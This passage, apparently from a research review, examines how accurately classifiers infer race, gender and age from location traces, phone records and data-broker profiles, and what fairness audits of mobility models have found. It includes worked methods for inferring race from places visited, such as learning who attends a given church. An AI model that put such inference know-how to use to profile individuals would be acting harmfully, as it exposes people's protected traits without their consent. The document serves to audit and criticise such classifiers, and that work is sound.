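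These errors can make gaps between groups look larger or smaller than they are. If an analyst misses the Black people who live in rich areas, those left in the "Black" group will tend to be poorer than Black people in general, and a gap in income or interest rates may look too large. The CRA study found that BISG inflated the gap in interest paid by African Americans by 87%. But *STRATA* (2025), which presents a newer name-and-address model, warns that using guessed race as a category can shrink the measured gaps, as weighting by probabilities did for Pipal and colleagues. An analyst can't assume that the errors cancel out, or know whether they make a gap look larger or smaller.

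Women are more likely than men to change their surname when they marry, which can make guesses based on surnames wrong. Argyle and Barber found that minority women were especially hard to classify. A guess based only on an address avoids the surname problem, but it gives partners who live together the same label. If they belong to different groups, the guess is wrong for at least one of them.

Argyle and Barber tried to reduce the errors with a second model that combined BISG's probabilities with other facts about the voter and the neighbourhood. They trained it on Florida's voters and gave extra weight to the smaller groups. In North Carolina, it reduced the share of Black voters misclassified from 34% to 27%, but raised the share of white voters misclassified from 7% to 8%. This is an improvement if the goal is equal recall, though the model still misclassified more than a quarter of Black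 voters.

### What visits add to a home

A location trace doesn't include a surname, but it shows where a person goes besides home. *FindYou*, by Riederer, Echikson and colleagues, describes a website that extends residence-based inference to these other places. Users import their locations from Foursquare, Instagram or Twitter. The site looks up the racial makeup of every census tract they visited, averages the percentages and guesses the largest group. It then asks them whether the guess was right. Riederer and colleagues chose the averaging rule because users could easily understand it, and they report no accuracy figures.

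In the first invented city, the rule would give a Black resident of the mostly white area the right label only if more than 57% of her recorded visits were in the mostly Black area. But a Black resident of the mostly Black area would lose his correct label if more than 43% of his visits were in the mostly white area, which a job there could easily cause. In the second city, every place is 45% Black, so the guess is always "white".

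The rule fails because it uses the people who live near a place instead of the people who go there. It would count attendance at a Black church in a mostly white tract as evidence that the church's members are white. A classifier trained on people whose race is known could instead learn who visits each place. Suppose the second city has a church attended by 30% of its Black residents and 2% of its white residents. That is 135 Black and 11 white people, so a churchgoer has a 92% chance of being Black. If the classifier labels all of them Black, recall for Black residents rises from 0% to 30%, and recall for white residents falls only to 98%. The other 315 Black residents still get the wrong label, because neither their homes nor their recorded visits distinguish them from white residents.

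According to Data-Pop Alliance's *Exploring the Applications and Implications of Social Media and Demographic Research*, a longer 2015 paper by the team behind the Instagram study, with the same title, suggests studying segregation across all the places people go, instead of only by home ZIP code. If we count visits instead of residents, the isolation index gives the average probability that a classifier would assign to a member's true group after seeing one random visit. If people mix more during the day than at home, one visit reveals less than a home address does, though many visits together could reveal more.

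As with repeated check-ins, how much visits add to a home address depends on whether they are new evidence, and people mostly shop and eat near where they live. In the first city, living in the mostly Black area gives a person an 80% probability of being Black. If everyone shops in their own area, shopping trips add no information, but a program that treated them as independent evidence would raise the probability to 95%. A white resident of that area would then be wrongly guessed to be Black with near certainty.

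The Instagram study found that white users in New York travelled farther from home than minority users did. Minority users' visits may therefore add less to what a classifier can infer from their home address, because more of those visits are close to home. Some nearby visits may still be informative, such as a visit to one of two churches on the same street, but only if the classifier can identify which church the person entered.

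## What error rates by group have been reported for demographic classifiers?

A non-exhaustive search of research preprints found no audit of a check-in or other mobility classifier by race, gender and age together. The closest match was *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which audits a program that predicts where people in Texas will go next, so the errors it measures are about places rather than people's traits. Direct evidence on demographic classifiers therefore has to come from studies with other aims that published results by group, or enough figures to calculate them.

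### Check-ins and GPS traces

Many location studies report AUC, which can't show whether a classifier makes more errors for women or for men. AUC measures how often the classifier ranks a random woman and a random man in the right order, so its value is the same whichever gender is treated as the positive class. The AUC of 0.559 for gender in Shenzhen could come from a classifier that misclassifies mostly women, mostly men or both equally.

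Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to error rates by group. *Predicting age and gender from network telemetry* (Kuang, Pobbathi and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by Akter and Holder that guessed gender from the places in people's GPS records. It was right for 66% of 185 observations, of which 62% were men. That accuracy is consistent with identifying every man but only 12% of the women, every woman but only 46% of the men, or anything in between.

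Zhong and colleagues give more to work with for the Weibo method. In Beijing, its gender guesses had a precision of 0.821 and a recall of 0.806, and 54% of the users who listed a gender were women. If the two figures describe a single gender, we can calculate recall for the other one, although Zhong and colleagues don't do so themselves. Let $b$ be the share of users who belong to the gender described, $r$ its recall and $p$ its precision. The classifier correctly assigns a share $br$ of all users to that gender and assigns $br/p$ to it in total. The difference consists of wrongly assigned members of the other gender, so

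$$\text{recall for the other gender}=1-\frac{b\,r\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-b)}$$

The same calculation works for Shanghai, where precision was 0.837 and recall 0.813:

| If the published figures describe | Women, Beijing | Men, Beijing | Women, Shanghai | Men, Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 81% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| **Men** | 85% | 81% | 87% | 81% |

So the gap would be about five points at most, and women's recall would be at least as high as men's. These results are approximate because the 54% covers both cities together.

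These estimates don't hold if the published figures are simple averages over the two genders. In that case the Beijing figures would imply a much larger gap, with recall of about 90% for women and 72% for men, or about 66% for women and 95% for men. Zhong and colleagues state that they average over categories for traits with more than two, such as blood type, but don't say this about gender. This suggests that the gender figures describe one gender, but it is weak evidence when the alternative is a gap of 18 or 28 points. A confusion matrix would have shown which reading is correct.

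Uğurel and colleagues also score their predictions about Seattle travellers over the whole test set. They report an average AUC for age, so readers can't tell which age bracket the models predict worst.

### Guesses by a language model

In October 2025, Xie and colleagues presented HiCoTraj, which guesses traits from a written account of someone's week. The account gives each visit's venue name, day, start and end times, and type of activity. It also summarises the week, for example by comparing the average number of activities on weekdays and at weekends.

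The language model then works through three prompts. The first is an instruction to list only facts, such as the kinds of venue, the usual hours and the order of visits, without interpreting them. The second is to infer the person's working hours, spending, social life and surroundings from these facts. The third is to make the guess. For income, the model rates five clues from 1 to 10, including how expensive the person's shops and leisure activities are and how affluent the neighbourhoods look. It then picks one of six brackets, from under $15,000 to over $200,000, rates its confidence on a five-point scale and ranks the alternatives.

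Xie and colleagues tested two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, on 6,000 people. They report accuracy and F1, which for a single group is

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. In the earlier example of 100 people, precision for those aged 60 or over was 67% and recall was 40%, which gives an F1 of 0.50. For the younger people, F1 was 0.90. The simple average of the two, called macro F1, is 0.70. This is well below the accuracy of 84% because macro F1 gives the small group as much weight as the large one. Xie and colleagues use macro F1 for income, and presumably for the other traits too.

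| Trait | Accuracy, Mistral | F1, Mistral | Accuracy, Qwen | F1, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Age (4 brackets)** | 0.442 | 0.318 | 0.366 | 0.330 |
| **Income (6 brackets)** | 0.293 | 0.133 | 0.285 | 0.143 |
| **Education (5 levels)** | 0.254 | 0.123 | 0.238 | 0.189 |

The income figures support Xie and colleagues' view that guesses are less reliable for small brackets. An average F1 of 0.133 over six brackets means the six scores add up to only 0.80, so if Mistral did moderately well on one or two brackets, it must have failed almost completely on the others. A program that put everyone in the same bracket and was right 29% of the time would have a macro F1 of 0.08, only a little lower than Mistral's.

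Mistral is more accurate than Qwen for all three traits but has a lower F1 for each. Someone who chose between them by accuracy would therefore pick the model whose correct guesses are spread less evenly over the brackets.

These results don't show which people the models misclassify. Xie and colleagues don't report recall for any bracket or the size of each bracket. Their dataset also records sex, but they report no results for predicting it and don't compare accuracy for men and women on the other traits.

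The three stages made little difference to accuracy. Leaving out either of the first two reduced the number of correct income guesses by no more than about 24 in 6,000. The much stronger language models now available might do better, but the test data probably limit the improvement.

The test data come from NUMOSIM, the synthetic dataset mentioned earlier, which simulates 200,000 residents of Los Angeles (Stanford, He and colleagues, 2024). A program trained on 180,000 samples from a 2017 US travel survey uses the traits of a person and the rest of the household to produce a schedule, such as work from 9 to 5 followed by an evening at home. A separate step then chooses a venue for each activity so that commuting times, distances and the number of places visited look realistic.

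As Stanford and colleagues describe it, that second step does not involve income. If it does not use income at all, a rich simulated person is more likely than a poor one to eat at an expensive restaurant only if they live or work closer to one. HiCoTraj's questions about luxury shops would then be useless on these data, though they might work well on real traces. The schedules do depend on people's traits, which may be why age was easier to guess.

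The synthetic data would also be a poor basis for a fairness audit. Stanford and colleagues compared simulated and real schedules for the population as a whole. If the simulator is less realistic for older people than for younger ones, a classifier's errors by age would partly reflect the simulator's inaccuracy.

### Phone records

Recall is available separately for women and men for classifiers that predict gender from phone records. Jahani, Sundsøy and colleagues (2017), in *Improving official statistics in emerging markets using machine learning*, studied more than half a million phone customers in two unnamed countries, one in Europe and one in South Asia. They wanted to help aid agencies find women in places where most people buy prepaid SIM cards and the phone company doesn't know who they are.

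They computed over 1,400 features per person from three months of records. Most describe calls and texts, such as how long someone takes to answer a message. Some describe movement, including the radius of gyration, how varied the person's locations are and how much time they spend at home. The features don't include where the home is. Movement mattered more in the South Asian country, where two of the five most useful features were the share of time at home and the variety of phone masts used on weekdays. In Europe, all top five features described calls or texts.

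Jahani and colleagues wrote that misclassifying one gender more often than the other would be "highly problematic" for their purpose, and they took unusual care to avoid it. Only 29% of people in the South Asian data were women, so they trained the model on equal numbers of women and men, then tested it on the original mix. They also chose the model's settings to make the F1 scores for the two genders as close as possible.

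| People classified | Recall for women | Recall for men |
|---|---|---|
| **Europe, everyone** | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| **Europe, most confident quarter** | 90.0% | 89.1% |
| **South Asia, everyone** | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| **South Asia, most confident quarter** | 83.9% | 77.0% |

The model's results are plainly balanced in Europe, but in South Asia it misses 33% of women and 24% of men. This nine-point gap is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the results are correctly balanced in both countries.

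The gap that remains after training on equal numbers of women and men suggests that the features describe South Asian women less consistently than men. The base rate is not an obvious explanation, because this training should move the cut-off close to the one for an evenly split population, which gave equal recall in the earlier example with bell-shaped scores. The reversal in the most confident quarter fits the explanation of less consistent features, since women who follow the typical pattern would be easy to identify while many others would look like men. Jahani and colleagues suspect that behaviour differs sharply, or even reverses, between rural and urban areas, but they don't report recall for each.

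Precision is a bigger problem for the aid agencies. In a population that is 29% women, the recall figures give a precision of about 54% for women and 85% for men, so nearly half of the messages about prenatal care would go to men.

For headcounts, known errors do less harm because an analyst can correct for them. If the model labelled a group consisting only of South Asian men, it would still call 23.6% of them women. Jahani and colleagues therefore calculate the share of women as

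$$\text{share of women}=\frac{\text{share labelled women}-\text{share of men labelled women}}{\text{recall for women}-\text{share of men labelled women}}$$

In a population with 29% women, the South Asian model would label about 36% of people as women, and the formula would correct this to 29%. In tests on groups with different mixes of women and men, the best methods were off by little more than one percentage point on average. Two other methods were off by 12 to 19 points, mainly because their recall was much lower for new people than for those in the training data.

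The correction assumes that recall is the same everywhere. Take a hypothetical case in which recall for women fell to 55% in rural areas while the error rate for men stayed the same. The corrected figure for a rural area with 29% women would be 21%, and an agency would plan for too few women. A cross-trait audit would catch this kind of error.

Jahani and colleagues tested the trade-off between overall accuracy and accuracy for rare age groups. A standard model trained on the European data explained 47% of the variation in age but made larger errors at the less common ages. Giving rare ages more weight reduced the explained variation to 35%. They preferred the weighted model, which is reasonable for an agency that needs to find elderly people.

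Kuang and colleagues found a smaller gender gap using data on about 11,000 prepaid customers in a Latin American country. The data cover app use, calls, texts and top-ups, but not location. The best model correctly identified 69% of men (758 of 1,101) and 66% of women (693 of 1,057). With samples this size, a three-point gap could easily be due to chance.

They also ran their age model on men and women separately. It seemed about equally accurate for both, although they give no figures. If they also trained it on each gender separately, the test doesn't show how accurate one model trained on everybody would be for each. The age result is also somewhat suspect, because the model guessed 69% of ages to within two years although no feature had a correlation with age much above 0.3 in absolute value.

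*Predicting customer's gender and age depending on mobile phone data* (2019) reports higher accuracy, at 85.6% for gender and 65.5% for age, using billing and contract information as well as call records. Both figures are for all customers together. According to the study, the owner of a phone line may not be its user, so labels based on ownership can be wrong. Jahani and colleagues took their European labels from phone contracts, so some of their model's apparent errors may be correct predictions about women using lines registered to men, or the reverse.

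*The Role of Gender in Social Network Organization* (2017) reached an AUC of 0.87 for gender on a sample that was 78% men. According to the journal version, its data combined questionnaires, movement and social contacts, so it isn't a test of location alone. It also reports F1 for women because of the gender imbalance. F1 is a better measure than accuracy here, but it doesn't give recall for either women or men.

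### Data brokers' profiles

Researchers have also bought guesses from data brokers and checked them against known identities. The most detailed test by race is *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage* (Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński, 2022). The researchers selected 8,930 North Carolina voters from each of four racial or ethnic groups, with the same mix of ages in each. They uploaded the voters' names and home addresses to the broker Experian and paid about $518 for the birth years, which they already knew from the voter file. They counted an age as correct if it was within one year.

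| Voters | Correct age | Wrong age | No match | Correct among those matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White** | 64% | 17% | 18% | 79% |
| **Black** | 59% | 20% | 21% | 75% |
| **Asian** | 55% | 23% | 22% | 71% |
| **Hispanic** | 51% | 23% | 27% | 69% |

The last column, which is calculated from the others, shows that missing records explain only part of the 13-point gap between white and Hispanic voters. Experian's ages were also less accurate for the Hispanic voters it did find.

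Accuracy varied even more when voters were grouped by ethnicity together with age or neighbourhood poverty. Experian had the right age for 65% of Hispanic voters over 54 but only 32% of those under 26. It was right for 67% of white voters in the ZIP codes with the least poverty, compared with 45% of Hispanic voters in the ZIP codes with the most.

The racial gaps remained when Kaplan and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and local poverty. They write that being Hispanic raised the risk of missing or inaccurate data by 83%, but in their model this is the increase in the odds, not the risk. They put the risk at 40% for a white man of average age in an area with average poverty. Raising the odds by 83% takes the risk to about 55% for an otherwise similar Hispanic man, an increase of a little over a third.

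This audit covers several traits in a commercial profile, but it doesn't test inference from location data. Experian looked people up by name and address, and may have had many of their birth years on record. The result shows that a broker's data can be less accurate for minorities, but not that its inferences from movement would be.

Other tests concern profiles attached to cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser. In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann and Tucker asked brokers about survey panel members whose gender and age were already known. The 14 brokers' accuracy on gender ranged from 26% to 63%, and only three exceeded 50%. Accuracy on whether someone was aged 25 to 34 ranged from 16% to 37%, compared with 18% by chance.

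The gender figures probably describe accuracy for only one gender. If a broker's two-way guesses were right only 26% of the time across both genders, a customer could reverse them and be right 74% of the time. Neumann and Tucker asked whether the cookies belonged to men, and Kaplan and colleagues describe what seems to be the same research as measuring accuracy for adult men. A broker that labelled most people as women would do badly on such a test and well on the same test for women. The figures are therefore poor evidence of a gender gap, though they give advertisers good reason to doubt the data they buy.

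Accuracy does vary with income and education. Neumann and Tucker found that brokers were more likely to have accurate profiles of people who were richer, better educated or owned their homes. Sapiezynski (2024) summarises five field tests covering 15 brokers, in which better-off people were more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one. Race, gender and type of job often mattered too, but their effects varied by country and between online and offline data.

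Brokers probably used little location data to build most of these profiles. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) say that brokers often build them from records of online browsing, and Neumann and Tucker also describe guesses based on browsing, such as using visits to websites about retirement homes as a clue to age. None of these tests isolates profiles built from phone locations, the kind of data that Kochava sold. There is also little sign that profiles have improved since the early tests. Neumann told The Record that the profiles many brokers sold in 2024 were no better than those measured eight years earlier.

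A classifier's recall for one racial group can also differ between regions. Matthew, Miller and Tucker (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Historical Injustice*, studied how Facebook once sorted users by "ethnic affinity", based on the content they engaged with. Relative to the population, Facebook labelled more users as African-American in former slave states than elsewhere. Matthew and colleagues conclude that the algorithm identified Black users better in those states because they engaged with more distinctive cultural content there. A movement classifier's recall could vary in the same way if the places Black and white residents visit differ more in some regions than in others, but nobody seems to have measured this.

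### The direct evidence by study

The table below includes the Washington transit study's guesses from first names but leaves out guesses of race from names and addresses. Only one listed study, by Jahani and colleagues, reports recall by group for a classifier that uses any movement data, and most of that classifier's features describe calls and texts. "Points" are percentage points.

| Study | Data | Trait guessed | Groups reported | Largest gap |
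|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zhong and colleagues** | Weibo check-ins | Gender | None; recall calculated above | About 5 points if the figures describe one gender; 18 or more if they are averages |
| **Uğurel and colleagues** | Travel diaries | Age, gender, income | None in the main results | Unknown |
| **Xie and colleagues** | Simulated visits | Age, income, education | None | Unknown; low F1 suggests poor results for small brackets |
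| **Jahani and colleagues, South Asia** | Phone records, including movement | Gender | Women, men | 9 points, women lower |
| **Jahani and colleagues, Europe** | Phone records, including movement | Gender | Women, men | 0.1 points |
| **Kuang and colleagues** | Phone and app use, no location | Gender | Women, men | 3 points, women lower; may be chance |
| **Abdelhalim and colleagues** | First names | Gender | Gender by race | 12 points, Asian women against white men |
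| **Kaplan and colleagues** | Broker records found by name and address | Age | Race, age, local poverty | 13 points by race; 33 between younger and older Hispanic voters |
| **Neumann and Tucker** | Broker profiles attached to cookies | Gender, age bracket | Income, education, home ownership | Better-off people more accurate; size not given |
| **Matthew and colleagues** | Activity on Facebook | Race | Black users by state | Better in former slave states; size not given |

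## What have fairness audits of other mobility models found?

Some of the models in these audits predict where a person will go next, some disguise whose trace it is, and one estimates how poor a person is. None infers race, gender or age, but the audits are still relevant because demographic classifiers learn from similar records. Missing visits and badly described venues could therefore harm those classifiers too.

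But a person whose movements are easy to predict can still be hard to classify demographically. Someone who only travels between home and the office is highly predictable, but millions of people of every race and age do the same. Wang and colleagues point out in their Shenzhen study that a next-place model ranks possible destinations using one person's history. A demographic classifier has to rely on patterns that members of a group share.

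### Next-place prediction in Texas

In *Mind the Gaps*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues audited a next-place model on passive location traces from 4.9 million Texas devices, collected between January and mid-April 2021. The model, MetaPath2Vec, builds a network that links people to the places they visited. It takes random walks through the network, from a person to a place they visited, then to another visitor of that place, and so on. People and places that often appear close together on these walks get similar coordinates. For each person, the model predicts the 20 places with the closest coordinates, and the auditors counted a success if the person went to at least one of them in the following week.

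They had no record of anyone's race, so they used residence-based inference, first with ZIP areas and then with counties:

| Group | Accuracy, ZIP areas | Accuracy, counties |
|---|---|---|
| **White** | 39.0% | 38.3% |
| **Hispanic** | 35.5% | 35.9% |
| **Asian** | 34.6% | 35.3% |
| **Black** | 33.5% | 35.1% |

Kumar and colleagues describe this as a difference of up to 15% between groups. That must be a relative difference, because the largest gap in the table is 5.5 percentage points.

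### How ZIP-area averages hide gaps

Suppose area $r$ has $n_r$ users, the model's accuracy there is $a_r$, and group $g$ makes up a share $p_{g,r}$ of the area's census population. The estimated accuracy for the group is

$$z_g=\frac{\sum_r a_r\,n_r\,p_{g,r}}{\sum_r n_r\,p_{g,r}}$$

This figure is an average of the areas' accuracies, weighted by how many of the group's members are expected to live in each area. The figure for Black users is low if many of them live in areas where the model does badly for everyone.

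The formula assumes that an area's users are a random sample of its residents, which is doubtful given how unevenly SafeGraph's phone data covered North Carolina's voters. It also assumes that the model is equally accurate for every group within an area, so it cannot detect differences in accuracy between those groups.

The first invented city from the discussion of residence has one area that is 80% Black and another that is 10% Black. If a model is right for 40% of white people and 30% of Black people, wherever they live, its accuracy is 32% in the mostly Black area and 39% in the other. From these figures, the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 38% for white people and 33% for Black people, which halves the true gap of 10 points. In the second city, where both areas are 45% Black, the estimated gap is zero.

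If each group's accuracy is the same everywhere, the formula multiplies the true gap by a measure of segregation. That measure is the Black share of the average Black resident's area minus the Black share of the average white resident's area. In the first city it is 72% minus 23%, or about half. Counties are usually more mixed than ZIP areas, which may be why the gap in Texas shrinks from 5.5 points to 3.2 when the auditors use counties.

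The true gap in Texas may therefore be larger than 5.5 points. It could also be smaller, if the model predicts Black residents better than their white neighbours, and we can't tell which from area averages.

Where people live probably explains some of the gap. The model was often more accurate in the suburbs of Dallas and Houston than in the city centres, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that a high density of places makes prediction harder. Demographic classifiers would presumably also be less accurate in dense areas.

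### Whose movements are predictable?

Self-reported traits allow a more direct comparison. *Learning Demographic-Conditioned Mobility Trajectories with Aggregate Supervision* includes next-place accuracy on real traces from the Virginia part of its smartphone panel, whose members had stated their age and gender:

| Age | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| **Under 30** | 58.7% | 63.8% |
| **30–40** | 54.9% | 56.8% |
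| **40–50** | 57.0% | 52.3% |
| **Over 50** | 56.5% | 52.1% |

A simple average over the four age groups gives 56.8% for men and 56.2% for women, so an audit by gender alone would have found almost no difference. But women were five points easier to predict than men among people under 30, and more than four points harder among people over 40. This is a good reason to audit combinations of traits, although some of the differences could be chance if the groups are small.

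In this study, women under 30 were the most predictable group, but men over 50 were the most distinctive in the places they visited. So the most predictable people are not necessarily the ones a classifier recognises best.

Other audits compare places instead of people. In *A fairness assessment of mobility-based COVID-19 case prediction models*, Erfani and Frias-Martinez (2022) found that the accuracy of two models built on SafeGraph data varied with the demographics of US counties. They suspect that the data capture less about older, poorer, less educated and rural people. Their explanation is plausible, but a correlation across counties can't show whose movements are missing from the data.

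*Comparing Fairness of Generative Mobility Models* (Wang, McFarland and colleagues, 2024) compared four models that estimate how many taxi trips people make between different parts of New York. Deep Gravity, a neural network that also uses map features such as points of interest, was the most accurate but the least even. The study scores unevenness by how much the spread of accuracy differs between the areas at either end of a social-vulnerability index, with 0 meaning no difference. For the index's race and ethnicity theme, Deep Gravity scored 8.22 and a traditional formula scored 0.70.

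The study suggests that this unevenness arises because maps describe places in poor communities badly. That would matter for demographic classifiers, which often depend on venue descriptions. But a similar neural network without the map features scored 7.86, so most of the unevenness must have another cause. The score doesn't show which areas got the worse predictions.

### A remedy with uncertain race labels

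Kumar and colleagues tried to narrow the gaps in Texas by changing whose data the model learns from. Their method adds 1,000 people to the training data at a time, retrains the model and measures its accuracy for each group. When choosing the next people, it gives each member of group $g$ a weight

$$w_g\propto\left[z_g\,(x_g+1)\right]^{-\beta}$$

Here $z_g$ is the group's current accuracy, $x_g$ is the number of its members already in the training data, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\beta=0$, everyone has the same chance of being selected. With $\beta=100$, the strongest setting reported, a group whose value in the brackets is 5% below another's gets about 170 times the weight. In practice, the method at this setting takes nearly equal numbers from every group, however small.

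They tested this in Tarrant County, which includes Fort Worth, with 10,000 people in the final training set. They measured total disparity, the sum of the accuracy gaps between all six pairs of groups. For MetaPath2Vec, it fell 37%, from 25.2 points to 15.8, with no loss of overall accuracy. For the second model, a transformer neural network, it fell only 8%. The "up to 40%" in the paper's abstract therefore describes the better of the two models, although the reductions were larger in the early rounds.

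The method needs a race label for each person, and an area's racial makeup doesn't provide one. Kumar and colleagues made labels by sorting people into four clusters with similar movements. The cost of putting person $i$ in cluster $g$ is

$$\lVert x_i-\mu_g\rVert^2+\lambda_g$$

where $x_i$ describes the person's movements and $\mu_g$ is the cluster's centre. The penalty $\lambda_g$ rises while a cluster is too large and falls while it is too small, until the sizes match the census shares of the four racial groups. The algorithm tries all 24 ways of assigning the four sizes and keeps the one with the tightest clusters.

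Within each area, the algorithm labels a cluster "Asian" based only on its size. If 6% of residents are Asian, the label goes to a group of users who move alike and make up 6% of the area's users, but they might be students or night-shift workers. The paper's calibration check compares the cluster sizes with the census, which the algorithm had already forced them to match.

Kumar and colleagues also find the ranking of the clusters reassuring, because the white and Hispanic clusters had the highest accuracy, as in the statewide audit. But these are also the two largest groups in Texas. A random training sample contains more examples from large clusters, so clusters of these sizes could produce the same ranking regardless of who was in them.

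The clustering is itself a demographic classifier based on location data, and nobody knows its recall for any group. The experiment shows that the method can narrow gaps between clusters of people who move differently, but not that the gaps between racial groups narrowed.

### Does balanced training data remove a gap?

A cleaner test of rebalancing uses groups that researchers can identify from a map. In *The Effect of Population and “Structural” Biases on Social Media-based Algorithms* (2017), Johnson, McMahon and colleagues tested two programs that guess locations on Twitter. One uses the words of a tweet and details from the user's profile. The other uses the known locations of accounts that have exchanged mentions with the user. The researchers counted a guess as correct if it was within 100 km.

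Rural material was scarce in both datasets, so the researchers retrained the programs on data with the census shares of urban and rural people, and then on rural data alone. The table shows the share of guesses that were correct:

| Training data | Text program, urban | Text program, rural | Network program, urban | Network program, rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **As collected** | 23.0% | 9.9% | 25.7% | 20.6% |
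| **Census shares** | 22.1% | 10.5% | 20.6% | 39.2% |
| **Rural only** | 5.0% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 59.2% |

Rebalancing the training data barely helped the text program. Even when trained only on rural tweets, it located rural tweets less accurately than the ordinary version located urban ones.

The network program became much more accurate for rural users. The accuracy gap reversed and grew, from 5 points in favour of urban users to 19 points in favour of rural ones, though Johnson and colleagues call the result less biased. The program makes no guess for most people. If we count those people as misses, its success rate fell from 3.4% to 2.6% for urban users and rose from 1.7% to 3.7% for rural users.

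Johnson and colleagues convincingly explain the difference between the programs. About 90% of the links in the network joined users in the same kind of county, so each added rural user mostly helped to locate other rural users. The text program depends on words that point to a place, and the most urban tweets contained 25% more of them than the most rural ones, so adding more rural tweets can't make up for the shortage.

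Balanced training data should also help a demographic classifier that has seen too few older people, but it should help much less if older people's location traces contain fewer demographic clues. Jahani and colleagues' South Asian model had a gender gap despite balanced training, which is consistent with one gender's traces containing fewer clues.

Rebalancing can also conflict with overall accuracy. The text program's highest overall accuracy, 21.0%, came from removing a quarter of the rural training data, which cut its accuracy for rural tweets to 6.8%.

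### Separate models for older cyclists

A more drastic option is to train a separate model for the minority. Wang, He and Zhou (2026), in *Towards Inclusive Mobility Modeling*, tried this with 1.5 million bike-share trips in Jersey City, of which people aged 65 and over made only 0.9%. They trained three versions of a simple model that picks each destination using only the current station: one on everyone's trips, one on trips by people aged 18 to 35, and one on trips by people aged 65 and over. They then compared each version's simulated trips with the older riders' real ones.

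| Measure | Older riders, actual | Trained on everyone | Trained on young riders | Trained on older riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average trip length** | 1,004 m | +4.5% | +6.3% | −2.0% |
| **Radius of gyration** | 958 m | +15.0% | +15.6% | −22.9% |

The separate model was best for trip length but worst for radius (how far trips spread out), probably because it had too few trips to learn from. A fine-tuned language model didn't solve the problem, since its version for older riders came within 6% of the true radius but overstated trip length by 18%.

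The paper's most dramatic result is much less trustworthy. The paper reports that the model trained on everyone overstated the entropy of older riders' destinations by 142% (4.41 instead of 1.82). But the entropy of a sequence can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of its number of trips. Wang, He and Zhou describe invented sequences with an average of 7.2 trips, so their average entropy can be at most $\log_2 7.2\approx 2.85$. Either the sequences must have been longer than described, or the paper must have calculated entropy differently.

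Sequence length also undermines the claim that older riders are more routine than younger ones, which is based on entropies of 1.82 for older riders and 4.15 for younger ones. The younger group's sequences averaged 134 trips, so they could include far more stations. The sequences also follow bikes instead of people, so seven trips on one bike may involve seven riders. This leaves modest evidence that a model trained mostly on younger people makes older people's trips too long.

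### Could the privacy audit have found a gap?

In *Analysing Fairness of Privacy-Utility Mobility Models*, Zhan, Haddadi and Mashhadi (2023) audited two models that alter location traces to make people harder to identify but try to keep the traces useful for predicting movement. They concluded that neither model treated people unequally by gender, age or employment.

Zhan and colleagues used data collected from volunteers' phones around Lausanne and Geneva between 2009 and 2011. The gender comparison covered 56 men and 33 women, and the age groups had between 5 and 38 members. They compared each group with the largest one and counted a score of at least 80% as fair. Women scored 97% to 98% for privacy gain. But under one model, Mo-PAE, the five people under 21 scored 46% and the nine oldest scored 76%. Zhan and colleagues mention these two failures beside their results, but write in their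 discussion that they observed no violation.

With so few people, neither a pass nor a failure is strong evidence. Privacy gains under Mo-PAE varied enormously. Even when two people had similar traces, their gains differed by more than 20% in well over 80% of pairs. As a rough guide, suppose that the standard deviation of the gains is half their average. The margin of error for the average of five people would then be about 44% either way, so neither the score of 46% nor a perfect 100% would reliably show whether the model treated groups equally. For the comparison of women and men, the margin would be about 21%, so the audit could have missed a gender gap as large as its threshold.

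The results for unaltered traces are more relevant to demographic inference. A program matched these traces to their owners about equally well in every group, scoring 94% or more. Like a demographic classifier, the program infers something about a person from a trace, but it uses what is unique to that person rather than what a group shares. The sample is also too small to rule out moderate gaps, and the data don't include race.

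### What language models assume about race and place

Language models need a separate audit because their answers can reflect assumptions from their training text as well as the location trace. In *Popular LLMs Amplify Race and Gender Disparities in Human Mobility*, Wu and Wang (2024) reversed the usual inference from places to demographics. They gave a model details about a person and asked which place that person had visited. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all well behind current models. One set of questions offered two places that Wu and Wang associated with wealth, such as a resort, and two that they associated with poverty, such as a soup kitchen.

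When given only a first name, GPT-4o chose a wealth-related place 97% of the time. When the question also stated race and gender, it chose one for 95% of white men, 93% of Asian men, 49% of Hispanic men and 33% of Black men. Gemini refused 87.5% of these questions about Black people and Claude refused 37.5%, so their results cover only the questions they answered.

Wu and Wang conclude that the models amplify real differences, but they could check this only for work-related trips. In the 2022 US travel survey, work accounted for 12.8% of white men's trips and 9.4% of white women's. GPT-4o chose a career-related place about six times as often for white men as for white women. It also chose one for 34% of Black men but 12% of white men, although work made up almost the same share of both groups' trips in the survey. The comparison is loose because the career-related places were conference,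 training and employment centres, not ordinary workplaces.

The researchers had no survey figures for wealth-related places. The forced choice may also exaggerate the racial gap, since a model that assigns only a slightly higher probability to a resort than to a soup kitchen could still output the resort every time.

Suppose a classifier applied GPT-4o's associations in reverse to equal numbers of Black and white men. It would give a man a 93% probability of being Black after one visit to a poverty-related place, and a 74% probability of being white after one visit to a wealth-related place. Its errors would fall on poor white men and rich Black men, much like BISG's errors in poor and wealthy neighbourhoods. This is a prediction, because Wu and Wang did not ask the models to guess anyone's race.

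Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?*, found similarly rigid assumptions in Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight language model. They gave it census and land-use profiles of neighbourhoods around Atlanta, Los Angeles, Miami and San Francisco. They asked it whether each characteristic should raise or lower measures of residents' movement, such as distance travelled, and compared its answers with phone data for 28 combinations of city and measure.

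Gemma associated a larger Black population with less movement in all 25 combinations where its answers showed a clear direction. Its clearer error was to associate a larger Asian population with more movement, again in all 25 clear cases, when the phone data showed the opposite relationship in 27 of 28 cases. These associations hardly changed from city to city. If a language model guesses race from movement in the same way, its errors could vary widely between cities, depending on where the associations hold.

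### Phone-based poverty estimates in Togo

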